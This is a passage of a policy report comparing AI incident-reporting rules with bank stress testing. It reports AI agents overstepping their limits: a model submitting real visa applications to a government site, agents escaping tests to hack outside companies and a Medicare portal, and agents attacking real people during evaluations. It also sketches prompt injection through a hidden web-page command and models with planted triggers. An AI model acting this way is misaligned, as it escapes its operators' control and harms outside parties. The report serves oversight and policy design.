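The federal document is titled "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the document defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

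Neither definition mentions injury, money or a victim. An ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by what happened to the target, meaning damage to a computer system or its information. In a control incident, the AI is the source of the trouble, and the main question is whether the operator's limits held. If an agent escapes from a test and touches nothing, the operator still learns that its containment doesn't work, which is useful to know before another agent escapes and does damage. The agencies' examples go well beyond hacking and include agents that contact outsiders, move physical equipment or make payments without authorisation.

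An Anthropic test shows how SB 53 and the federal practices differ. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. SB 53 would plainly not require a report. Under the federal practices, the applications look like unauthorised communication with an outside party, although it is debatable whether they were "significant". Anthropic reported them to the government anyway.

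The federal definition counts an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a web page, and a shopping agent reads the page and sends the attacker $10,000. The agent has broken its owner's limits, but the definition treats the payment as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. The same applies if someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger into a model. This distinction makes some sense because an agent that strays unprompted needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has fooled. Other cybersecurity rules may also cover the attack.

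But the exception excludes much of what people worry about, including deliberate misuse, and makes classification depend on a cause that investigators may not know for weeks. If an unexplained payment appears in a developer's logs, the developer cannot tell at first whether the agent acted alone or obeyed a hidden command. It would be safer to report such cases immediately and classify them later. The definition also leaves unclear whether an agent that persuades another to break a rule counts as an "adversarial source".

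The EU has a related problem. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. No single system had malfunctioned, so no provider would have had an obvious duty to report. The federal definition at least allows for "one or more" agents, but it still requires that they broke an operator's limits, and each fuel station's software was presumably doing what its owner wanted.

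### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026. Its tasks include reviewing how federal agencies learn of AI breaches and failures, and it may recommend responses under existing government powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Five days later, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms and other incidents, the force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Axios first reported the demand in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

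UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But the force named no penalty and no means of checking whether companies comply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a similar warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's statement is not a law, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A developer might still comply because it wants government contracts or fears an investigation. The force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

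The government's next steps suggest that the duty did not yet exist in law. According to Hoefer, at its first formal meeting, a few days after the demand, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. The federal practices came out the next day and described reports to NIST and the NSA as voluntary, in addition to any existing legal requirements. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa forms as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

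As of December 2026, the reporting process still appears unfinished. The force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to deliver its recommendations. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news article on a later White House meeting with the companies, reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and that an independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January. These arrangements may turn up incidents, but they do not settle when a developer must report one, or to whom.

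That gap has already mattered abroad. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Setting a short deadline for a first, incomplete report and naming a contact to receive it would address both problems.

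### Proposals for a better system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, offers the most systematic way to compare such rules. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

1. What policy goal the system serves.
2. Who submits reports and who receives them.
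3. What types of incident it covers.
4. Whether it covers only harm that has happened or also near misses.
5. How the authorities enforce reporting.
6. Whether reporters can stay anonymous.
7. What happens after a report arrives.

These choices depend on one another. If the goal is to help insurers set prices, the system needs comparable counts of actual harm and can use a form with fixed fields. If the goal is to discover new risks, it needs reports of near misses and open-ended descriptions. By this standard, SB 53's design doesn't match its aim well. Its trigger and its recipient, an emergency services office, suit disaster response, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. Reporting rules with that aim should cover the Hugging Face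 breach.

Singer and colleagues support the law's general approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. They also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They count triage, the sorting of reports by urgency and importance, among the early decisions that will shape how the law works for years. An office without skilled staff could fail to recognise an important report, much as the FAA did with its alerts near Washington.

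*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, makes seven recommendations in response to that year's incidents. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, evaluation and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face agents were. It also recommends independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI considers such voluntary investigations too limited in scope, and EU law does not require outside investigations.

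Two of GovAI's other recommendations would help investigators work out what happened. The first is more reliable attribution, so that someone whose system an agent has entered can find out whose agent it was. The RubyGems case illustrates the need, because four months passed between the suspension of registrations and the researchers' public account. The second is rules on which data developers must preserve. The federal practices already suggest keeping model weights, logs and records of actions that a system blocked, to the extent an investigation needs them.

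GovAI's remaining proposals are to trial safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, and to require developers to plan how to fix a failure. Someone would check that they fix it and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. This follow-up requirement may be the most valuable of the seven proposals, because without it reports could go unheeded, as the controllers' warnings about the helicopter route in Washington did.

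Gailmard and colleagues model AI reporting on public health, starting from harms that technologies cause once people are using them. This approach suits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, since patients and doctors may be the first to notice. It works much less well for an agent in a closed test, because only the developer can see what the agent did until it reaches somebody else's computer. Frontier AI probably needs one reporting system for harms in use and another for incidents in closed tests, and a single form would serve neither very well.

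### Compulsion, protection and secrecy

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from disclosures that no law clearly required, which supports the case for voluntary reporting. A voluntary system can also accept vague or embarrassing reports that a legal definition would exclude. But it lets companies decide what the public learns and when. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mandatory reports can also be late, as those on medical devices have been, but a legal requirement makes lateness a violation.

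*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Aviation has long done something similar. For frontier AI, it seems reasonable to make reports mandatory whenever an agent escapes its limits and reaches an outside system. Such events are fairly easy to define, and the developer is often the only one who can explain them. Voluntary reports could cover odd behaviour that stayed inside the test.

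A company that reports an escape also gives prosecutors and plaintiffs a description of what it did wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes safe harbours against legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages for participating in good faith. The investigations after the Hugging Face breach show that companies have some reason to fear liability, though they may exaggerate the risk. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself.

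A safe harbour could let a negligent company escape responsibility by reporting an incident quickly. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the rule protects. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent copied a hospital's patient records, and reports it within 72 hours. A narrow safe harbour would spare the developer some regulatory penalties, or stop prosecutors from using the report as evidence, but the hospital could still sue. A broad one would also block the hospital's lawsuit, leaving the hospital to bear its own losses so that the government could get the report.

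The narrow version is much easier to defend and closer to the aviation scheme, whose protections exclude accidents and crimes. But a pilot who reports a mistake is protecting their own licence, whereas an AI engineer who notices an escape usually has no licence at stake and works for the company that decides whether to report it. Protecting employees who go to the authorities themselves may therefore matter as much as protecting the company. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, and the EU's anonymous channel serves the same purpose.

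Confidentiality involves a similar compromise. Developers will write more candidly if rivals and attackers cannot read their reports, and someone could use an account of how an agent escaped to repeat it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But if only one company and one office know about a fault, other developers may have it too and not look for it, as Anthropic's late search of its own test records showed.

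Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use this channel unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body behind the agreement, stresses getting timely, usable information to the right people. An industry channel can do that quickly for its members, but legislatures and hospitals cannot learn from it what went wrong.

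NASA's solution, removing names and publishing the rest, will work less well for AI. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few details would often identify the company, whereas thousands of pilots might have misread a given chart. A more practical arrangement would be to give regulators the full report, send other developers a technical warning as soon as the fault is safe to describe, and publish a plain account later. Unlike the state laws, the federal practices also include as a recipient the organisation whose system the agent entered, even if it was not the agent's final target.

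### How many reports would be too many

A broad reporting trigger could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. As an illustration, if the industry carried out ten million runs a year like those in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the rate Anthropic found would give about 430 cases of unauthorised access. Near misses would add an unknown and probably much larger number, so the total depends heavily on the definition of a near miss. If it includes every command that a filter blocked, automated systems could generate millions of reports.

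Other industries handle large volumes of reports by requiring less detail or follow-up for some of them. NASA's analysts read every aviation report but follow up only some in depth, and the FDA lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. An AI rule could likewise require an individual report whenever an agent reached an outside system, and periodic counts of events that stayed inside the test. Those counts should include the number of runs and a few full examples, since a total alone would hide anything unfamiliar. The regulator should also publish them, to avoid repeating the FDA's mistake of keeping reports from its old summary programme out of public view.

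An overload of reports is a hypothetical problem for now. SB 53's definition is so narrow that it excluded the best-known AI incident of the year. If a regulator receives too many reports, it can raise the threshold after a year, knowing what it will exclude. But it has no evidence for lowering the threshold if it receives no reports at all. It therefore makes sense to start with a fairly broad trigger and a fixed date for reviewing it.

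### What public incident databases add

Anyone can read the public databases of AI incidents, and their editors can add entries without a developer's permission. The databases include harms that the frontier laws do not cover, such as a false arrest after a mistaken face match, and incidents involving companies too small for those laws to apply. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Public databases come closest to providing one, since regulators' files are mostly confidential.

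CSET (2025), a report by a Georgetown University research centre, explains that the few independent incident databases rely mainly on news and other published accounts. This is a weakness because journalists may cover some kinds of incident far more often than others. Suppose that in one year a chatbot gives 1,000 people harmful medical advice and AI agents break into ten companies. If journalists cover one in 500 of the medical cases and half of the break-ins, a database will contain two entries about advice and five about break-ins. A reader who took the entries as a representative sample would conclude that break-ins were more common, although there were 100 times as many cases of harmful advice.

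Press coverage also leaves out most near misses, because an event that harmed nobody rarely becomes a story unless the company announces it. Reporters can also cover an event without recognising that an AI was involved. RubyGems' users could see its trouble with malicious files in May 2026, but OpenAI's part in it became public only in September. The facts published by June would have given a database editor no reason to file the episode under AI.

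## How bank stress tests look for losses that have not happened

Incident databases and reporting laws become useful only after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Bank supervisors don't want to wait that long, because the failure of one large bank can bring down others and deepen a recession. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) therefore calculates each year what an imagined recession would do to the largest banks, and normally requires more capital from those that would lose the most. The first such test, in 2009, helped end a panic. But two mortgage companies did well on an older test, run by another regulator, months before they became insolvent. And in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed in a way that the Fed's main scenario did not cover.

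### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to pay back, mostly money from shareholders and past profits. When borrowers default, shareholders bear the loss first, and depositors bear none of it as long as some capital remains.

A stress test begins with a hypothetical scenario rather than a forecast. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) chose a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. Banks with large trading or custody businesses must also assume that their biggest trading partner suddenly defaults. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) explains that unemployment in the scenario normally has to reach at least 10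 per cent, however healthy the economy is. His reason is that in good times borrowers look safer than they are, so a model may understate how many will default in a downturn.

Models then estimate the bank's losses and income under the scenario. One might estimate how many mortgage borrowers would default with unemployment at 10 per cent, and how much the bank would recover by selling their homes after a 30 per cent fall in prices. Others estimate what the bank would still earn from interest and fees. The Fed mostly uses its own models, with detailed data from the banks, so that a bank can't pass by making optimistic assumptions about its loans.

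The last calculation compares what would be left with a legal minimum. In simplified form:

Capital ratio after stress = (capital + income before losses − losses) / risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily. For example, an ordinary business loan might count in full, while a government bond might not count at all. The simplified formula leaves out taxes, dividends and any change in the size of the bank.

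Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the stress scenario, it earns $3 billion before losses and loses $9 billion.

(12 + 3 − 9) / 100 = 6%

The minimum is 4.5 per cent, so the bank passes. If it loses $11 billion instead, the ratio is 4 per cent and it fails. The models therefore matter a great deal, because an error of about a fifth in the estimated losses changes the result.

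In the 2010s, the Fed could respond to a bad result by stopping a bank from paying its shareholders. Since 2020 it has used the result to set a "stress capital buffer", which each bank must hold on top of the 4.5 per cent. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. In the first example the ratio falls by 6 points. If planned dividends add half a point, the bank needs 4.5 + 6.5 = 11 per cent, which is less than the 12 per cent it has. With the larger losses it would need 13 per cent, and would face limits on dividends and share buybacks until it had raised more capital.

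### Why the buffer also covers other causes

The scenario determines how much capital a bank holds, but that capital can absorb a loss whatever caused it. If the invented bank loses $9 billion to fraud instead of a recession, it still ends with a capital ratio of 6 per cent. A stress test based on a property crash is therefore still useful if a war causes the losses instead. Surveillance and incident reporting lack this advantage, because a regulator has to recognise a fault before correcting it.

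A capital buffer protects a bank only against financial losses smaller than the buffer. The bank also needs enough cash to stay open, because even a bank with plenty of capital can run out of cash within days. *Building a banking regime for the future*, a 2026 speech by Bailey, a British bank regulator, distinguishes capital, which absorbs unexpected losses, from liquidity, which lets a bank repay depositors without selling its assets in a hurry.

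### The 2009 test

By the autumn of 2008, investors did not know how much the largest American banks would lose on mortgages, and the banks could not give a convincing answer. According to Barr, who was at the Treasury during the 2009 test, investors assumed the worst. Bank shares fell, which made it harder to raise the capital that would have reassured people.

In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and other supervisors began testing the 19 largest banking companies together. The Fed's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), which reported the results that May, describes two scenarios covering 2009 and 2010. One followed the consensus forecast, and the other assumed a deeper and longer recession. Each bank estimated its own losses, starting from ranges the supervisors supplied, and could depart from a range only with evidence. Supervisors then checked the estimates against their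 own benchmarks.

In the worse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion in two years. Their loans would lose 9.1 per cent of their value, more than in the worst two years of the 1930s. The simplified formula gives a rough picture of the 19 banks combined (in billions of dollars):

| | All Tier 1 capital | Common equity only |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the end of 2008 | 836.7 | 412.5 |
| Income and other resources | + 362.9 | + 362.9 |
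| Losses not already written off | − 534.9 | − 534.9 |
| Capital after stress | 664.7 | 240.5 |
| Share of risk-weighted assets (7,814.8) | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Target for each bank | 6% | 4% |

Tier 1 capital includes common equity, which is the ordinary shareholders' stake and takes losses first, as well as other kinds of capital such as preferred shares. The banks had enough Tier 1 capital, but too little of it was common equity. Ten of the 19 fell short, by $185 billion in total. The combined figures for all 19 imply a gap of only about $72 billion, partly because they let some banks' surpluses offset other banks' shortfalls. Several of the ten had already sold assets or restructured their capital since the end of 2008, and many had earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the amount they still had to raise to $75 billion.

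Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank secret. This time they published the results for each bank by name, because they thought greater clarity would reduce uncertainty. Announcing that ten large banks needed more capital could help calm a panic because investors already had doubts about all 19. The results cleared nine banks and showed the size of the shortfall at the rest.

Bank shares recovered after the announcement. Nine of the ten banks raised private capital by the November deadline, and the price of insurance against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. This fits the view that publication restored confidence, and Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, note that the test was widely considered credible. But it is hard to tell how much the test itself contributed, because the Treasury had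 promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately, the government was guaranteeing bank funding, and the Fed was supporting the wider economy. Barr himself says that the government backstop played a big role. Publishing the same shortfalls without the promise of capital might have made the panic worse.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Frame and colleagues studied an earlier stress test that was much less successful. The companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the test. When it came into force in 2002, three prominent economists wrote that companies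 meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

Both companies reported capital well above the requirement in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In early 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still indicated that they had far more capital than they needed. In September the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

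Part of the trouble was the model that predicted mortgage defaults. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed a good deal. To separate the model's errors from those of the scenario, Frame and colleagues gave the old model the house prices and interest rates that later occurred. It still predicted that only about 0.5 per cent of the companies' standard 30-year loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2 per cent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 per cent in 2008. Over the whole crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the predicted rate.

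OFHEO could have corrected much of this with data available at the time. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same model every quarter using the latest seven years of loans, its errors after 2006 fell by about half. In data from before 2000, a borrower who put down less than 10 per cent of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who put down more than 40 per cent. In the newer data, that ratio had risen to 16 by the end of 2008. Adding facts such as the borrower's credit score improved the forecasts further.

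The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO based it on the worst regional losses it could find, which were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the test fell by 11 per cent from peak to trough, compared with 18 per cent in the real crash. Prices in the test also rose for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default, so the fall came after much of the danger had passed.

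Frame and colleagues estimate that a regularly updated model with the extra facts about borrowers would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier than mid-2008. They estimate that if the model had also used the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, it would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006. The first result is more damning, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues also caution that a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail might do more harm than good, so a crash worse than the scenario does not by itself prove that the scenario was a mistake.

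The test also covered only the mortgages the companies already held. The loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008, so even an accurate test in 2006 would have left them out. OFHEO had considered including future business, but this would have meant guessing how many mortgages the companies would buy and how risky those mortgages would be.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without ever taking the Fed's stress test. A law passed after the 2008 crisis had required tests for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold in 2018, and under the Fed's later rules most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion took the test only every second year. Silicon Valley Bank grew past $100 billion in 2021, but the rules gave it time to prepare, so its first test would have come in 2024.

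The usual test might not have helped much anyway. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds start paying 4 per cent, because a buyer will accept the lower payments only at a discount. The Fed raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 4.5 per cent a year later. But the test's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a recession with short-term rates near zero, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession. Under those scenarios, the bank's bonds would have kept or gained value.

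Accounting rules also hid the losses. A bank that says it will keep a bond until it matures does not have to deduct a fall in the bond's market price from its capital unless it has to sell the bond. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of such losses, nearly as much as all its shareholders' equity.

On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits. Most of the deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and many of the customers knew one another. Depositors were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed the bank that morning. A stress test that estimates losses over two years of recession is poorly suited to a run this fast.

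The Fed's main scenario still assumes falling interest rates. Rates fell less in the 2026 test than in the previous one, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that this reduced banks' projected gains on securities. Falling rates are a reasonable assumption for most recessions, but a different test is needed to find a bank's exposure to rising rates.

### Starting from failure, and testing firms together

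The simplest response is to run more than one scenario. When Barr was vice chair for supervision, the Fed tried several that did not affect capital requirements, including one with both high inflation and high unemployment ("stagflation") and one in which large nonbank financial firms failed. Under new rules, the Fed will also test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks a year and use whichever causes the bigger loss. More scenarios make it less likely that everyone prepares for the same event, but someone still has to think of each one.

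A reverse stress test begins with the failure and works backwards. Regulators in Britain and the EU require banks to run them. The invented bank with $12 billion of capital and $3 billion of income falls below the 4.5 per cent minimum if it loses more than

12 + 3 − 4.5 = $10.5 billion

Its staff then look for events that could cost that much. Perhaps only a combination could, such as a property slump and the collapse of one large borrower. They can also start from a cash shortage. If a bank has $100 billion of deposits and can raise $20 billion by tomorrow evening, it fails if customers withdraw more than a fifth of their money by then. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank who started from this kind of calculation might well have asked who the large depositors were and how quickly they could all withdraw their money, even if nobody expected interest rates to rise.

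A reverse stress test makes people look at weaknesses that the official scenario ignores. They can still find only the routes to failure that they can imagine, and managers may dismiss an unwelcome one as too unlikely. A bank with hundreds of possible routes also has to decide which are worth preventing.

Neither method accounts for the harm firms do to one another. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, points out that the Fed's test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once. Suppose three investment funds each plan to raise £10 billion in a crisis by selling company bonds, but buyers will take only £15 billion near the normal price. Each plan would work on its own, but if all three funds sell on the same day, prices collapse, and other firms that own the same bonds lose money and may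 have to sell too.

System-wide exercises test for this kind of conflict. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran one with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. It described the same market shock to all of them and asked what each would do. It then worked out how their combined actions would affect the markets and asked them to respond again. Some funds turned out to be counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. Testing a single firm could not have shown this, because each side's plan looked reasonable on its own.

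The Bank is now running a second exercise on private credit and private equity, which City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* describes as its first system-wide exercise. Officials can't compel these firms to take part, but the best-known ones, including Oaktree and Carlyle, have agreed to. A House of Lords committee asked the Bank to move faster, but the governor kept to the original timetable, partly to limit the burden on the firms. The final report is due in early 2027. Meanwhile, several large American private credit funds have had to restrict withdrawals. An exercise that takes more than a year can show how a market is likely to behave in a crisis, but the crisis may happen before the exercise is finished.

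### Should banks see the test in advance?

American banks have long complained that the Fed sets their capital requirements with models they cannot fully check. In December 2024, the same month the Fed announced that it would change the test, their trade associations sued, arguing that it should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them for comment, including equations, assumptions and the reasons behind them (Federal Reserve, 2025). FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

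The banks have a fair case for openness. The buffer is a legal requirement that can cost a bank billions of dollars, and people who must obey a rule normally get to see it and object. Outsiders may also find mistakes. No one corrected OFHEO's model for years, and a bank that knows its own loans could notice if the Fed's model handled them badly. Results that swing from year to year also make planning hard. The trade groups argued in a joint statement that openness would make the test more accurate and allow more prudent planning, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍.

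Barr compares full publication to handing out the exam questions in advance. He gives the example of some banks that, in the late 2010s, bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing the contracts at prices they could not afford, so the contracts improved the capital ratio in the test but made the banks hardly any safer.

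Supervisors eventually dealt with those contracts, which banks had learned to exploit without seeing the full models. The other problems Barr worries about would be harder to police. If the published model underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, every bank has a reason to make more of them, and a single error in the model could then become a weakness of the whole banking system. Banks may also stop investing in their own ways of finding risks and copy the Fed's. And they are likely to object only to the parts of a model that make their capital requirements too high, so years of comments could steadily lower them.

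Both sides can cite Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The law required OFHEO to publish everything about its test, which Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, call a "fully disclosed stress test that failed spectacularly". In their later paper, they suggest that OFHEO may never have updated the model because having to publish every change made changes cumbersome. Barr cites the case as a warning. But publication also failed to produce the outside scrutiny that its supporters hope for, or at least any that changed anything. The case is weaker evidence about banks preparing for the test, since the outdated model would have been wrong even if neither company had tried to exploit it.

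It seems sensible to treat the models and the scenarios separately. Outsiders can check a model for errors without knowing next year's scenario. A bank that knows the scenario early can rearrange its investments just before the test, though a supervisor can limit this by testing the investments the bank held on a date before the scenario was published. That would not stop banks from gradually shifting towards loans for which the models project low losses. The Fed could reduce that risk by revising its models often, but a long public consultation makes this difficult.

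### What the Fed decided

In February 2026 the Fed kept every bank's buffer at its existing level until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr dissented (Federal Reserve, 2026). He wanted new buffers based on the 2026 test, and he objected to holding banks to outdated figures and to model changes that made the test less severe.

All 32 banks passed in June, with projected loan losses of more than $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the process in 2020, and no bank came within two points of the minimum, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*. Bowman said the results underscored the strength of the banking system. That may be true, and the Fed attributes part of the improvement to higher interest income, but an easier test would also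 have produced better results. Barr had calculated in 2025 that the new models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised the projected capital ratios in the two previous tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected a change in how it projects income to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results. If the invented bank needs a buffer of 6.5 per cent after one test and 8.5 per cent after the next, its requirement will be 7.5 per cent. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without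 much effect on their overall level, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline. The drawback of averaging is that if a bank becomes much riskier in a single year, only half of the increase will show up in its buffer at first.

Barr cast the dissenting vote. The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December, according to *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026).

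Barr would have preferred to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed would set higher fixed buffers by ordinary regulation and use the test to look for weaknesses. It would then have no legal reason to publish the models for comment, and could change the scenarios whenever a new danger appeared. Barr accepts that fixed buffers would fit each bank's risks less closely, so a cautious bank might have to hold as much capital as a reckless one. The Fed could impose an extra requirement on an unusually risky bank, but would have to justify it case by case. A bank also has less reason to take a test seriously if the result has no automatic consequences.

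## Stress tests for frontier AI

Tests of frontier AI mostly work the way Barr would like bank tests to work. A developer or a government institute puts a model in a difficult situation to look for weaknesses, and the result rarely has an automatic consequence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran two tests of this kind in 2026. In one, agents attacked real people outside the test, a behaviour AISI had not been looking for.

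### Matching the parts of a bank test

| Part | In a bank test | For frontier AI | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A severe recession | A hard task or a hostile user, with a given set of tools and safeguards | Yes |
| Exposure | The bank's loans and investments | Everything the model can reach, and everyone who relies on it | Partly |
| Loss model | Equations that turn unemployment into defaults | None that experts accept | No |
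| Buffer | Capital | Several separate protections | No single one |
| Pass mark | A capital ratio of 4.5 per cent | Thresholds that developers mostly write themselves | Partly |
| Consequence | A larger buffer, or limits on dividends | A delay, a restriction or extra safeguards | Partly |

A developer can list the tools it gives an agent, but this covers only part of the exposure. The developer may not know which organizations depend on the model, such as hospitals that would struggle to sort their referrals if it went offline.

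The missing loss model is a bigger problem. A test of an agent produces a rate, such as the share of runs in which it attacks an outsider. To turn that into a yearly number of successful attacks, an analyst would need something like this:

Attacks = tasks × share that resemble the test × share in which the agent attacks × share that safeguards miss

The test measures only the third factor. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year, they attack in 10 per cent of situations like the one in the test, and safeguards miss 1 per cent of those attacks. If one ordinary task in 10,000 resembles the test, the formula gives 100 successful attacks a year. If one in 10 million does, it gives one successful attack every ten years. Nobody has good data for choosing between those two frequencies, and the analyst would still have to estimate the cost of each attack. Even with years of mortgage records,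 the model used by Fannie Mae's regulator predicted only a fraction of the defaults.

AI has no single equivalent of capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause, but three kinds of protection partly serve the same purpose. A developer can keep a security margin, for instance by building a test environment that could contain a more capable agent than the one being tested. The developer can also practise shutting a model down and restoring the systems it has damaged. Organisations that rely on a model can keep a backup service that works without it.

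The backup comes closest to capital, because it helps whether a cyberattack, a court order or an ordinary fault has taken the model offline. Its size is also measurable. If a hospital uses a model to sort 2,000 referrals a day and its staff can sort 500 by hand, the backlog grows by 1,500 a day. A hospital that can tolerate a backlog of 3,000 can manage without the model for two days. But a backup cannot recover a stolen file, and shutting a model down helps only after someone has noticed the trouble, so organisations need a mixture of measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that includes isolating compromised systems while keeping critical services running, maintaining tested backups and practising incident response.

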